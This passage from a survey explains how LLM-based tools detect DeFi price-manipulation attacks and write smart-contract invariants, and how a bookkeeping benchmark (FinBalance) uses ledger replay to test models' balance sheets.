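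Software first decodes the transaction, extracts the functions that seem to calculate prices, and lists how much each relevant balance changed. All of this goes into a prompt. The model has to state the price rule it finds in the code, then score from 1 to 10 both the statement that a token's price increased and the statement that it decreased. The scores also indicate how confident the model is.

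Other software reconstructs what the trader did. A raw transaction contains only transfers between accounts, so the software represents them as a graph whose arrows are numbered in transfer order. To find an exchange of tokens, it looks for a path that leaves the trader's accounts, follows the arrows in order and returns with a different token. It finds deposits, withdrawals and loans with similar searches. It then uses fixed rules to check whether the operations and the price changes together match one of eight patterns. In one pattern, the trader buys a token, its price rises, and the trader sells it, all within one transaction.

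The model therefore never tracks a balance. It receives the changes ready-made and returns only directions, so the prompt can dispense with quantitative calculation.

### A direction from two signs

In an example that Zhong and colleagues print in full, a pool's balance of a token called SVT falls by about 1.5 million, and its balance of USDT, a token meant to be worth one dollar, rises by about 296,000. The pool's code isn't public, so the prompt states that the pool follows the constant-product rule.

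As in the first pool example, the signs of the balance changes are enough to tell which way the price moved. The pool has more USDT and less SVT, so the price of SVT must have risen. The fine-tuned model gave a 9 to the statement that SVT became more expensive and a 1 to the opposite, with the scores reversed for USDT. The two amounts in the prompt have 25 and 24 digits, and the model could have produced these scores without using any of them. When the rule is known, a few lines of ordinary software could make the same judgment by comparing the two signs.

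Even a model with perfect arithmetic could not calculate the new price from this prompt, because the prompt lists only the changes in the balances and not the balances themselves. In the fee-free pool with 1,000 A and 1,000 B, the first trade puts in 100 A and takes out 90 B, and the price of A falls by 17%. A pool with 1,000,000 A and 905,000 B would also give 90 B for 100 A, but the price of A would fall by only 0.02%.

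### The direction of a median

Custom pricing rules can make it harder to judge even whether a price rose or fell. The lending service UwULend valued the token sUSDe at the median of eleven prices. Ten came from five pools that traded a related token, USDe. Each pool supplied its current price and a moving average, which stays the same within a block of transactions.

The prompt for this case contained the price code and a list of balance changes. One pool, for example, had gained 14.4 million USDe and lost 14.3 million of the dollar token DAI. When a pool holds more USDe and less of the other token, its current price for USDe falls, but the averages stay the same. If some prices fall and none rise, the median can't rise. The fine-tuned model described the rule as a median and gave a 9 to a fall in the price of sUSDe and a 1 to a rise.

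This was correct, since the price had dropped by about 4.2%. DeFort missed the attack because it compares price changes with a token's normal range, and 4.2% was inside that range. Asking only for the direction of the change avoids having to choose such a threshold.

Strictly speaking, though, the signs establish only that the median didn't rise. It may not have moved at all, as a smaller example with five prices shows:

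| Situation | Sorted prices | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The price of 1.00 falls to 0.95 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.99 |
| The price of 0.99 falls to 0.95 | 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 1.00 |

In both trades one pool's price drops to 0.95, but only the first trade changes the median. A model given only the balance changes can't tell the two trades apart. In the UwULend case, a fall was a good guess because several pools' balances had changed by millions of tokens, but the model had no way to derive it.

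### When the changes pull in opposite directions

In a constant-product pool, both balance changes move the price in the same direction. Under other pricing rules, they can move it in opposite directions, and the net direction then depends on the amounts.

Suppose a contract values a pool by adding up the value of its tokens, and the pool gains 100 A and loses 90 B. If both tokens are worth $1, the pool's value rises by $10. If A is worth $1 but B is worth $1.20, it falls by $8. The signs of the balance changes are therefore not enough to determine whether the pool's value rises or falls.

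The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo missed two of the attacks that reached it, and Zhong and colleagues attribute both misses to the need for exact calculation. In one, the price depended on the balances of several tokens in a pool and on prices from outside the blockchain, much as in the example above. In the other, the contract used a complicated formula with exponents. The researchers suggest letting the model write a short script and having software run it.

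Better arithmetic alone wouldn't be enough, because DeFiScope's prompt leaves out the opening balances.

### A thousand trades with two right answers

The training data came from 1,000 simulated swaps in a single pool, half in each direction. Zhong and colleagues ran the swaps with random amounts on a snapshot of the Ethereum blockchain and recorded how the pool's two balances changed.

From these they drew 96 pairs, about 80 for training and 16 for checking progress on examples outside the training set. They put each pair into the prompt, let a model write an answer and checked it by hand. If the scores were wrong, they swapped the scores of the two opposite statements. Each finished answer first gives the price rule extracted from the code and then the reasoning from that rule to the scores. Training cost $8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and $25 for GPT-4o.

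The results below come from the earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues, which has 96 examples. The files they released with the later conference version contain 800 examples for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and add an open model, Phi-3-medium.

Because every example uses the same pool and the same rule, the training data has only two correct sets of scores, one for each direction of trade. The amounts vary but never affect the answer. Training stopped once a model got all the validation examples right, which it could do just by identifying which of the two balances had increased. Data like this can teach a model to answer in a fixed series of steps, but it can hardly teach it to calculate prices.

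The training set also overlaps slightly with the test. The pool trades a token called BTC20, and one of the 95 attacks involved the same token, but a single case can't explain the results.

### What fine-tuning added

Zhong and colleagues ran DeFiScope on the 95 attacks with each model before and after fine-tuning. Seventeen attacks never reached the model. Eight of these were spread over several transactions, which DeFiScope can't connect, one involved a non-standard token, and eight had code that was missing or didn't compile. The model's answer could affect the result for the remaining 78 attacks.

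| Model | Detected, of all 95 | Standard price rules, of 48 | Custom price rules, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, original | 58 | 40 | 18 (60%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 76 | 48 | 28 (93.3%) |
| GPT-4o, original | 63 | 37 | 26 (86.7%) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 75 | 46 | 29 (96.7%) |

Zhong and colleagues report the totals and percentages, and the other counts are calculated from them. With fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-Turbo detected 18 more attacks and GPT-4o detected 12 more. For comparison, DeFort detected 50 of the 95 attacks and DeFiRanger detected 49.

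The improvement on custom rules is the most interesting result because the training examples contained only the constant-product rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of ten detections out of 30 is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o gained only three, which could easily be chance because each model ran only once.

The custom-rule percentages also overstate DeFiScope's performance on such contracts. Of the 42 attacks on custom rules, apparently only 30 reached the model. If the other 12 are counted as misses, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo detected 28 of 42, or 67%.

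Zhong and colleagues conclude that what the models learned about one price rule transfers to others. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to follow the prescribed steps more strictly. When they read the answers, the biggest change they noticed was that the fine-tuned model strictly kept to those steps, extracting the rule first and then reasoning from it. The original model also gave scores but followed the steps less strictly.

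The counts for the original GPT-4o fit this explanation. It detected 87% of the attacks on custom rules but only 77% of those on standard rules, nearly all of which used the constant product. If it could handle a median, it should also have been able to handle two signs. Its failures on the easier rule probably came more from how it answered than from how well it understood prices.

The experiment can't settle this, because the fine-tuned models learned the steps and the price examples together. To separate the two, one could fine-tune a model on the scores without the reasoning, or prompt the original model twice, first for the rule and then, with the rule filled in, for the scores. If the original model then did as well as the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning would have taught only the order of the steps.

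Both models are also long out of date, with versions from November 2023 and August 2024. This kind of fine-tuning might add little to thinking models, which already work step by step.

### Detecting attacks without judging prices

Even a perfect detection score would measure price reasoning only indirectly. Several of DeFiScope's patterns match either of two price changes, such as a rise in one token's price or a fall in another's, so a model can get one of them wrong and still detect the attack. A test made up of attacks also contains no cases where the right answer is that nothing suspicious happened.

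Zhong and colleagues tested separately for false alarms. DeFiScope flagged none of 96,800 ordinary transactions. It flagged 153 of 968 transactions that a security company had found suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 147 of those as price manipulation. These are good results for a detector, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. Ordinary trades move prices all the time but rarely come in the sequences that the patterns require. Five of the six false alarms arose because the software mistook a trader's own contracts for an exchange.

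A direct test would compare the model's predicted direction for each price change with the prices that the contract's code produces. The 100 test examples released with the conference version could be used for this, but if they all come from one pool, they have the same two right answers as the training data. A useful test would need many different rules, including some under which the balance changes push the price in opposite directions.

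*DeFiFusion* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a newer detector, identifies attacks without explicitly judging prices. It uses a language model only to convert a contract's code into a list of numbers that represents the code's meaning. It combines these numbers with features of the transaction, and a separately trained classifier decides whether the transaction is an attack. The system detected 222 of 225 known attacks, and about 96% of its alarms were correct.

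DeFiFusion also discards most of the precision in the amounts. Before encoding a number, it caps it at 10^20 units, which is 100 tokens for a typical token contract, and compresses it on a logarithmic scale. Cao and colleagues used a different set of attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with DeFiScope's. But they show that a detector can find nearly all the attacks in a collection without calculating any balances or stating which way a price moved.

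### Whether a price can be influenced at all

PriceSleuth, presented by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting State Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts Using LLM and Static Analysis*, does not require the model to infer even the direction of a price change. It aims to warn of attacks before they happen, when there are no balance changes to examine. It therefore checks whether an outsider could influence a price and whether the contract would then act on that price.

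PriceSleuth uses GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, in three steps. The model first finds the statement in the code that calculates the price. Software then traces which variables feed into that statement, and the model judges whether an outsider could control any of them. Finally, software traces where the code uses the price, and the model judges whether a distorted price would do damage. For example, if a contract calculates a reward from a pool's current reserves, a trader can change the price, and therefore the reward, by trading in the pool.

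The prompts ask the model to simulate answering five times in the background and return the most common answer. This differs from the majority votes in the MD5 experiment, which came from separate calls. A model that writes one answer may not have made five attempts, and any it did make wouldn't be independent.

PriceSleuth detected all four incidents in its test, each in less than a minute. With only four incidents, its true detection rate could be as low as about 50%, since a detector with that rate would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The test included no harmless contracts, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers leave fine-tuning to future work, so their results don't show whether DeFiScope's training was necessary.

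### A wider test in November 2026

In the largest comparison so far, *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 276 real attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of about $524 million, and compared seven detectors. SmartCat, which doesn't use a language model, performed best among those they could run on this collection, detecting 139 attacks (50.4%).

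Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't run DeFiScope because its fine-tuned model isn't publicly available, so they quoted its original result of 76 out of 95 attacks detected. The other tools' results give little indication of how it would do on the larger collection of 276 attacks. DeFiRanger detected 52% of the 95 attacks and 25% of the 276, but DeFiTainter, another older detector, detected about 35% of both.

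The study did run two other detectors that use language models, on the contracts' source code instead of past transactions:

| Detector | Model | Attacks detected, of 276 | False alarms, of 441 reputable applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | GPT-4o | 134 | 54 |
| PMDetector | GPT-4.1 | 87 | 13 |

*LLM-Powered Detection of Price Manipulation in DeFi* (2025) introduced PMDetector, which used the newer model and detected fewer attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. The model can't be the main reason, because the detectors use it to answer different questions. GPTScan first selects functions by their names and by keywords in the code, while PMDetector first looks for a path along which an outside value could reach a sensitive operation. If this first step finds nothing, the detector doesn't query the language model.

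In one of the missed attacks, a contract took its price directly from an exchange's current quote. GPTScan extracted 13 functions from the contract, but the names involved didn't match its rules, so it never passed the faulty function to GPT-4o. DeFiScope has the same weakness. Of its 19 misses, 17 occurred before the model could evaluate a price, so a stronger model wouldn't have prevented them.

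Wu, Wang and colleagues used the same models as the original papers to keep the comparison fair, so the study has no results for the strongest models of 2026. Current models may be much better at finding a price rule and judging its direction, but these detection rates can't confirm that.

### Faults that a price direction doesn't reveal

In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that looking for price changes is too narrow. They sorted the attacks by what had gone wrong in the contract. In 27.2%, the contract trusted a current market price that a trader could move. In another 26.1%, a token's own code changed a pool's balance outside the normal trading rules, which distorted the price. These two causes account for 60% of the attacks in DeFiScope's test, so its 80% detection rate is weaker evidence of how well it detects attacks with rarer causes.

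In 9.4% of the 276 attacks, the contract credited or charged one user with the wrong amount. All prices and totals may still be correct, as they were in the first pool example when the wrong trader received the 90 B. In other cases, the contract reads a number before updating it. One lending contract used an old exchange rate to check whether a customer could afford a loan, and fetched the new rate only afterwards. To find this fault, a reader has to track which value the program holds at each line.

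Sometimes every number changes in the right direction and only the amounts are wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe a pool that gave people shares in return for depositing two tokens. The contract calculated how many shares each deposit would justify and issued the smaller number, but kept both deposits in full.

Suppose this pool holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B and has issued 1,000 shares. Someone deposits 100 A and 90 B. The A would justify 100 shares and the B would justify 90, so the contract issues 90. The pool now holds 1,100 A and 1,090 B and has 1,090 shares outstanding. If the depositor immediately redeemed the 90 shares, they would get back 90 B but only about 90.8 A, and the other shareholders would keep the remaining 9.2 A. Both balances and the number of shares went up, as they should after a deposit, so the loss can be detected only by calculating with the exact amounts or by checking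 that a deposit never leaves its owner with less than they put in, apart from rounding.

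## Writing the conditions that balances must satisfy

A rule that no deposit may leave its owner with less than they put in would stop the faulty share contract, whatever the amounts. Writing such a rule doesn't require working out any balances, because the contract already calculates them and can check them against the rule at every transaction. A language model could therefore help protect balances by writing the invariant, without tracking the balances itself.

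Solidity contracts enforce conditions with `require` statements, which cancel the transaction if the condition in the brackets is false. The last two lines of this simple vault, in plain code, are both true in every correct run:

```
withdraw(user, amount):
    require(amount <= credit[user])
    pay(user, amount)
    credit[user] = credit[user] - amount
    total_credit = total_credit - amount
    require(vault_money >= total_credit)    # useful
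    require(credit[user] >= 0)              # catches nothing
```

Suppose the vault holds 100 coins and owes 60 to Ana and 40 to Ben, and Ana withdraws 10. The vault should then hold 90 and owe 90. If the programmer forgot both subtractions, the vault holds 90 but still owes 100, so the first condition fails and the contract cancels the payment. The second condition, which compares Ana's credit of 60 with zero, would pass whatever the code did, because Solidity normally stores such amounts as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative.

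Even the useful condition doesn't catch a withdrawal that lowers Ben's credit instead of Ana's. Requiring the vault's money to exactly equal what it owes would be stricter, but a single extra coin would then block every withdrawal, and on Ethereum people can force coins into a contract without using its deposit function.

### Filling in a missing condition

Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, fine-tuned a model to write `require` conditions by imitating the programmers of existing contracts. They collected 514,506 distinct Solidity files, which contain about 5.3 million `require` statements. For each training example, they removed one condition from a file and trained the model to restore it from the code before and after the gap. This method, called fill-in-the-middle, needs no labels identifying faulty contracts.

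They fine-tuned two versions of CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one on 20,000 examples and the other on 100,000. Nearly a third of the files were too long for the model's input, so software cut each contract down to the function with the gap, the functions that call it, the stored variables and the headings of the other functions.

In the first test, the models had to restore 5,000 conditions from contracts outside the training examples. The model trained on the larger set produced 4,835 results that compiled, compared with 3,130 for the original CodeLlama. Part of the gain came from learning where to stop, since the original model sometimes finished the condition and then began a new function in the middle of the old one.

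A separate program marked each condition correct if it was logically equivalent to the one the programmer had written, as `a >= b` is to `b <= a`. The version with more training data got 2,226 of the 5,000 right, and the original model got 1,176.

The last test used 108 contracts with known exploits. The researchers selected the faulty function, and the model wrote a condition for its start, its end, or both. An attempt succeeded only if it stopped the exploit and the contract still passed its ordinary tests.

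| Model | Identical conditions, of 5,000 | Equivalent but worded differently | Exploits blocked, of 108 (start / end / both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, original | 959 | 217 | 16 / 10 / 13 |
| Fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 1,328 | 362 | 16 / 20 / 22 |
| Fine-tuned on 100,000 examples | 1,840 | 386 | 21 / 22 / 20 |

Five times as much training data raised the number of identical conditions by more than a third but didn't raise the best exploit score. It also made the model less dependent on placement. With the larger training set, the model needed only one condition per function to reach a score of 22, instead of two.

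The lead over the original model, 22 exploits against 16, is small enough to be partly luck. Fine-tuning also didn't help with every kind of fault. The original model blocked four exploits that relied on a contract ignoring a failed call, and the fine-tuned versions blocked none of them.

### Compiling, matching and protecting

The scores fall from 97% for compiling to 45% for equivalence and 20% for the exploit test. A drop is to be expected, although the last score comes from different contracts. Code compiles if its grammar is right and its variables exist, so the always-true condition in the vault would compile. Equivalence measures agreement with a programmer, who may also have left a gap. Only the exploit test measures protection, and only against one known attack.

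When the model's condition was close to the original but not equivalent, it was weaker about as often as stronger (237 and 209 cases). In one case, the programmer had required a positive amount and a total within the supply limit, but the model required only a positive amount. Elsewhere it doubled the highest permitted fee from 25 to 50. It also multiplied an amount by 10^18 before comparing it with a balance. If the amount is already in the token's smallest units, an account would need 10^18 times the correct balance.

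A model can also stop any exploit by writing `require(false)`, which makes the function fail for everyone. Both fine-tuned versions did this 20 times. The ordinary tests catch such conditions, but a condition can pass them without stopping the exploit. In 324 attempts, the version with more training data left the contract working 220 times and stopped the exploit in only about 63 of those.

One of the harmless failures concerned a function that pays out money before lowering the customer's balance. If the customer is itself a contract, it can call the function again during the payment and collect more than once. The model required a positive amount at the start and a minimum balance at the end, but both conditions can hold throughout the theft.

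Recognizing a likely condition is much easier than following values through a run. Withdrawal functions usually start by checking that the amount doesn't exceed the customer's balance, and a model can learn to write this check from the names in the surrounding code. The most impressive success that Eshghie and colleagues report involved no numbers. A token called APEMAGA let anyone destroy almost all the tokens in anyone else's account, and an attacker used this on a trading pool to drive up the token's price. The model wrote a condition requiring the caller to own the account, which blocks the attack.

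*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of conditions more directly. The researchers had three general models write conditions for a library of Solidity code, introduced small errors into the code, such as changing an addition to a subtraction, and counted how many errors the conditions exposed. Conditions from the best combination of model and prompt, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, exposed 26% of the errors, compared with 32% for conditions written by people.

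About 90% of that model's conditions ran, so whether a condition ran was again a poor measure of its strength. With two worked examples in the same model's prompt instead of none, the share of conditions that ran rose from 76% to 79%, but the share of errors exposed fell from 16% to 9%. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

### Conditions that are too strict

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (August 2026), Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues tried to write by hand, for each of 53 real attacks on Ethereum, a condition that would have blocked it. They succeeded for 28 attacks and confirmed that each condition would have worked. They found no suitable condition for the other 25, although they knew how each attack worked and allowed up to eight hours per case.

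FLAMES suggested conditions for all 28 contracts but matched the handwritten condition in only two. Two older tools that derive conditions from past transactions matched none. This scoring may be too harsh, because a different condition could block the same attack and the researchers didn't run the suggestions against the attacks.

The researchers also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions with the handwritten conditions, and 98.3% had the same outcome. But 93% of these transactions came from two busy contracts, and in the remaining contracts the conditions changed the outcome of about 19% of transactions. Some of the changes were desirable because they stopped earlier attacks. But of the 1,526 changed transactions, 969 came from contracts where the researchers judged their own condition too strict. For one savings contract, they allowed only its governing account to call a function. An automated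 helper had made 88 of the 93 earlier calls to that function, and the condition would have blocked all 88.

One of the two conditions that FLAMES matched had the same weakness. It required a price to stay within 10% of a reference value, which would have changed 41 of 49 earlier transactions, mostly by rejecting legitimate requests during ordinary price swings. A model's condition can therefore match an expert's and still be too strict for practical use.

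### Labels from a model, rules from people

In an earlier system, described in *Detecting Bugs with Substantial Monetary Consequences by LLM and Rule-based Reasoning* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024), people rather than the model wrote the conditions, as 119 general rules about how financial quantities may combine. GPT-3.5 Turbo only labelled what the inputs and stored variables mean, choosing from six options: a user's balance, the contract's reserve, a debt, a price, an interest rate, or the share left after a fee.

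Software then carried the labels through the code. A user's balance multiplied by the share left after a fee is labelled a balance after fees. Multiplying that by the same share again breaks a rule, because it charges the fee twice. With a 10% fee, 1,000 tokens would become 900 and then 810. The system can find this error without using any of these numbers, much as a physics teacher can reject a sum of metres and kilograms.

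Zhang and Zhang left this step to software because the label of a result follows mechanically from the labels that go into it. Asking the model to label every variable would have cost more and given it more chances to make mistakes. The software can also apply the rules across functions, even when the whole project is too large for the model's input. When Zhang and Zhang instead showed the model examples of accounting errors and asked it to find more, most of its warnings were false.

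The model's labels agreed with people's in 62 of 82 cases, or 75.6%. That is a modest result, since 55 of the 82 were users' balances, and labeling every case a user's balance would have scored 67%. The model evidently based many labels on the variables' names, because agreement fell to 31.7% when the researchers replaced the names with neutral ones such as `v1`.

The rules nevertheless found 19 of 21 accounting errors, a recall of 90.5%, and they found the same 19 when people supplied the labels. Most of the wrong labels were on variables unrelated to the errors. The 21 exclude another 19 errors of kinds that the rules don't cover, such as a "greater than" sign in place of "less than", so the system found just under half of all 40. The labels don't reveal errors in which a calculation combines the right kinds of quantity but gets the amount wrong.

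### Borrowing conditions from other contracts

*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing conditions by comparing a contract with established ones. A small language model extracted the checks from 43,749 long-running, active contracts. For each function under review, the system retrieves up to five similar functions and keeps the checks that most of them share. A larger model then judges whether the reviewed function lacks any of these checks and whether the omission is dangerous.

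Their main example is Euler, a lending service that lost about $197 million in 2023. One of its functions let customers give away tokens that served as security for their loans. The function checked that a customer had enough tokens to give away, but not that the remaining tokens would cover the customer's debt. A withdrawal function in another lending contract includes both checks.

On contracts from real attacks, LogicScan found 66 of 70 faulty functions and raised 19 false alarms, while GPT-5.2 without the borrowed conditions found 43 and raised 192. The improvement shows the value of good reference material more than an ability to follow balances. Common practice can also mislead, as half of LogicScan's 75 false alarms across all the tests came from contracts with a sound but unusual design.

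LogicScan misses attacks like the one on Balancer, an exchange where tiny rounding errors built up over many trades. Each trade looks acceptable on its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the fault requires tracking the accumulated error from step to step.

### Judging whether a condition always holds

To judge whether a stated condition holds, a model has to consider every possible sequence of transactions. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) tested this in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* with 667 questions about variants of five contracts. One question was whether the sum of all customers' credits in a bank can ever exceed the bank's money. GPT-4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 92%. The Certora Prover, an established commercial checker, could express 494 of the questions. It scored 77% on those, and GPT-5 scored 91%.

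This is better evidence of reasoning about changing balances than filling in a familiar line is, though a model can still answer yes or no correctly without calculating the exact amounts. Some of the remaining errors were numerical. In two real audits, GPT-5 made four mistakes with numbers in scientific notation, but it stopped making them when the researchers told it to convert the numbers to ordinary decimals first. It also missed a fault in how a contract rounded numbers.

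Some conditions look obviously true but are false, such as the claim that a withdrawal from the bank contract changes only the caller's credit. The withdrawal itself lowers only the caller's credit, but the caller may be a contract that, on receiving the money, passes it to a second contract. If the second contract deposits the money in the bank before the withdrawal has finished, its credit goes up. Certora wrongly reported the condition as true, while GPT-5 found the exception.

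In *Neuroforger*, Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026) had GPT-5 write each counterexample as a program, then ran it to prove that the condition could be violated. They confirmed violations of 48 of the 52 false conditions they counted and raised no false alarms on the 57 true ones. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a condition is true, since four of the 61 conditions for which GPT-5 produced no working counterexample were false.

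## Accounting with correct entries and wrong totals

Double-entry bookkeeping also has an invariant. Every transaction changes at least two accounts by equal amounts, so a business's assets (what it owns) always equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (what is left for its owners). Bookkeepers call the two sides of an entry debit and credit. A debit raises an asset or an expense and lowers a liability, and a credit does the reverse.

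Suppose a shop opens the month with 1,000 in cash and no debts. It buys stock for 300 on credit, pays 200 of that bill, and then pays 100 in rent.

| Entry | Debit | Credit | Cash | Stock | Unpaid bills | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balances | | | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Buys stock on credit | Stock 300 | Unpaid bills 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Pays part of the bill | Unpaid bills 200 | Cash 200 | 800 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
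| Pays rent | Rent 100 | Cash 100 | 700 | 300 | 100 | 900 |

Rent is an expense, so it reduces equity. In every row, cash plus stock equals unpaid bills plus equity. The last row is the closing balance sheet.

Suppose a language model writes all three entries correctly but leaves out the rent when it adds up the closing balances. It reports cash of 800, stock of 300, unpaid bills of 100 and equity of 1,000. Both sides come to 1,100, so the sheet balances, although cash and equity are each 100 too high. Ordinary software can find the mistake by applying the model's entries to the opening balances, a method called ledger replay. This gives the correct 700 in cash and 900 in equity.

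### Two scores for the same answer

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used ledger replay to test six models. Each record in the benchmark contains invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from one month, quarter or year of an invented business. The model also gets the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a closing balance sheet. The researchers wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them into records and calculated the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the records and rejected none.

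The full test has 480 ordinary records and 230 with a deliberate contradiction between documents. For the ordinary records, the reported score is the share in which the model's own balance sheet is correct to the cent. The replayed score is the share in which software computes the correct sheet from the model's entries.

| Model | Reported | Replayed | Gap in points | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
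|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 | 53% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 | 91% |

In at least 195 of the 480 records, DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that lead to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same error slightly less often.

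GPT-5 had no gap and was the only model that reasoned before answering, though at a low setting. The other five ran with reasoning off and had to write the entries and the sheet immediately as structured data. The entries contain amounts but no running balances, so a model has to add up all the cash entries at once when it reaches the closing cash figure. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, no model could reliably add more than about six looked-up numbers that way.

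This explanation is plausible, but the results don't include any model run both with and without reasoning. Tumpati and colleagues tried to add a DeepSeek reasoning model and left it out because too few of its answers were in a readable format.

Grok-4.3, run without reasoning, submitted just 40% of the expected entries, so its gap of only four points doesn't indicate success. A model that submitted nothing would have a gap of zero. Similarly, a model that overlooks the shop's rent payment writes two entries and reports 800 in cash. Replaying those entries also gives 800, so the entries and the sheet agree even though both are wrong.

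If Grok-4.3 had added its own entries perfectly, it would have scored only 35.0%. Its reported score was still the second best of the six, presumably because it completed the simpler records and omitted entries mostly in the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also left out nearly half the entries but has a gap of 26 points, so omitting entries doesn't by itself eliminate the gap.

### How correct the entries are

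Gemini had the best replayed score, 54.8%, but its entries still gave a wrong balance sheet in nearly half the records. Replay is more lenient than an accountant would be. All expenses reduce equity, so if a model books the rent as travel costs, the balance sheet comes out the same. Replay also doesn't check which documents the model cites.

Gemini often cited the wrong documents even when its entries had the right accounts and amount. This happened in 52% of such entries in a smaller set of 143 records, 120 ordinary and 23 with contradictions, which Tumpati and colleagues used for most of their further experiments. A firmer instruction about citations lowered this share by only 1.4 points, while removing all irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. Gemini evidently followed the instruction to cite evidence but had trouble picking out the right documents.

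In the full set, Gemini cited the wrong documents for 3,890 otherwise correct entries. It left out 1,033 entries, added 584 that didn't belong, got the amount wrong in 202 and chose the wrong account in 85. The figure of 202 is probably too low, because the scoring program recognises a wrong amount only when the accounts and citations are right. It counts an entry with a wrong amount and wrong citations as one missing entry plus one extra.

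Accuracy also fell with difficulty. The easiest records have about 8 to 12 documents and simple transactions, while the hardest have 25 to 35 documents and combine topics such as leases, deferred tax and foreign currency. On the smaller set, Gemini's reported score fell from 88% at the easiest of five levels to 0% at the hardest, and its replayed score fell from 100% to 46%. On what appears to be the full set, the reported score fell from 95% to 2%.

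In one of the hardest records, a manufacturer receives a bill for £37,480.16. At that day's rate of 1.3234 dollars to the pound, it owes $49,601.24. By the time it pays, the rate is 1.3720 and the payment costs $51,422.78. The model has to book the debt at $49,601.24, clear it at the same amount, and record the remaining $1,821.54 as a currency loss. This requires connecting an invoice, a notice of the exchange rate, a payment advice and a line in a bank statement. On records with foreign currency, no model's entries led to the correct sheet more than 8% of the time.

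The hardest records are also longer, but length seems to matter less than the accounting. Tumpati and colleagues gave Gemini only the relevant documents, then added 5, 15 or 30 irrelevant ones. The replayed score dropped by 16 to 18 points in all three cases, so the first five irrelevant documents caused nearly all of the drop.

### Showing a model its own differences

Telling Gemini to follow a guided procedure or to check its work changed the reported score by at most 2.5 points. One possible reason is that the answer still had to contain only structured data, so a model with its reasoning switched off had nowhere to write out the check.

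Feedback from ledger replay helped far more. Software replayed the model's entries, compared the result with the model's balance sheet, and returned any differences for one revision. If the model had recorded the shop's rent payment but left it out of the closing balances, the message would list current assets as 1,100 submitted and 1,000 replayed, a difference of 100, with a similar line for equity. If the model had left the payment out of its entries as well, the replay would match the balance sheet and the software would have no difference to return.

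With this feedback, the reported scores of Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 30 to 33 points. Tumpati and colleagues also compared feedback with repeated attempts on 45 records where Gemini's entries were good enough to give the right sheet but its reported sheet was wrong. One round of feedback fixed 38 of these. When Gemini instead made three fresh attempts and software picked the one most consistent with its entries, only 13 came out right.

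Tumpati and colleagues point out that the message contains no correct answers, but when the model's entries are right, the replayed totals are correct too, and the model can fix its sheet by copying them. The gain therefore confirms that the entries were often right, but it doesn't show that the models got better at adding them up.

If software can get the totals by replaying the entries, there is little reason to ask the model for them. In the main test, having software print the replayed sheet would have raised DeepSeek Chat's score from 6.7% to 47.3% without a second attempt.

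### Balanced books from contradictory documents

The feedback also had a drawback. When the documents in a record contradict each other, the model should raise a flag, name the kind of contradiction from a list of 23, and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty. Without feedback, the six models flagged a problem in 80% of their attempts on the full set and named the right contradiction in 72%.

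With feedback, the share of contradictions named correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. With only 23 records, these drops amount to 12, 4 and 3 records, and Gemini's could be chance. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's gain on ordinary records from 32.5 to 35.8 points but increased its loss on contradictions from three records to five.

In one contradictory record, an invoice charges no tax even though the customer's tax exemption certificate has expired and another document gives the local rate as 8.25%. A model that misses the contradiction can book the invoice as it stands and still produce a balance sheet that matches its entries. Replay only checks the entries against the balance sheet, so it can't detect the expired certificate.

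If the model has also made an addition error, the feedback draws attention to that instead. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the list of differences pushes the model to make the numbers agree when it should be questioning the documents. This explains why a contradiction the model missed at first stays hidden. But the score can fall only if the model also omits flags it would otherwise have raised. Perhaps it sometimes raises a flag but also drafts a balance sheet, then drops the flag while correcting the sheet.

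It would be safer to ask the model about contradictions separately, before any calculation, and to keep its answer even if it later revises its work. The researchers didn't test this.

### One transaction and hundreds of accounts

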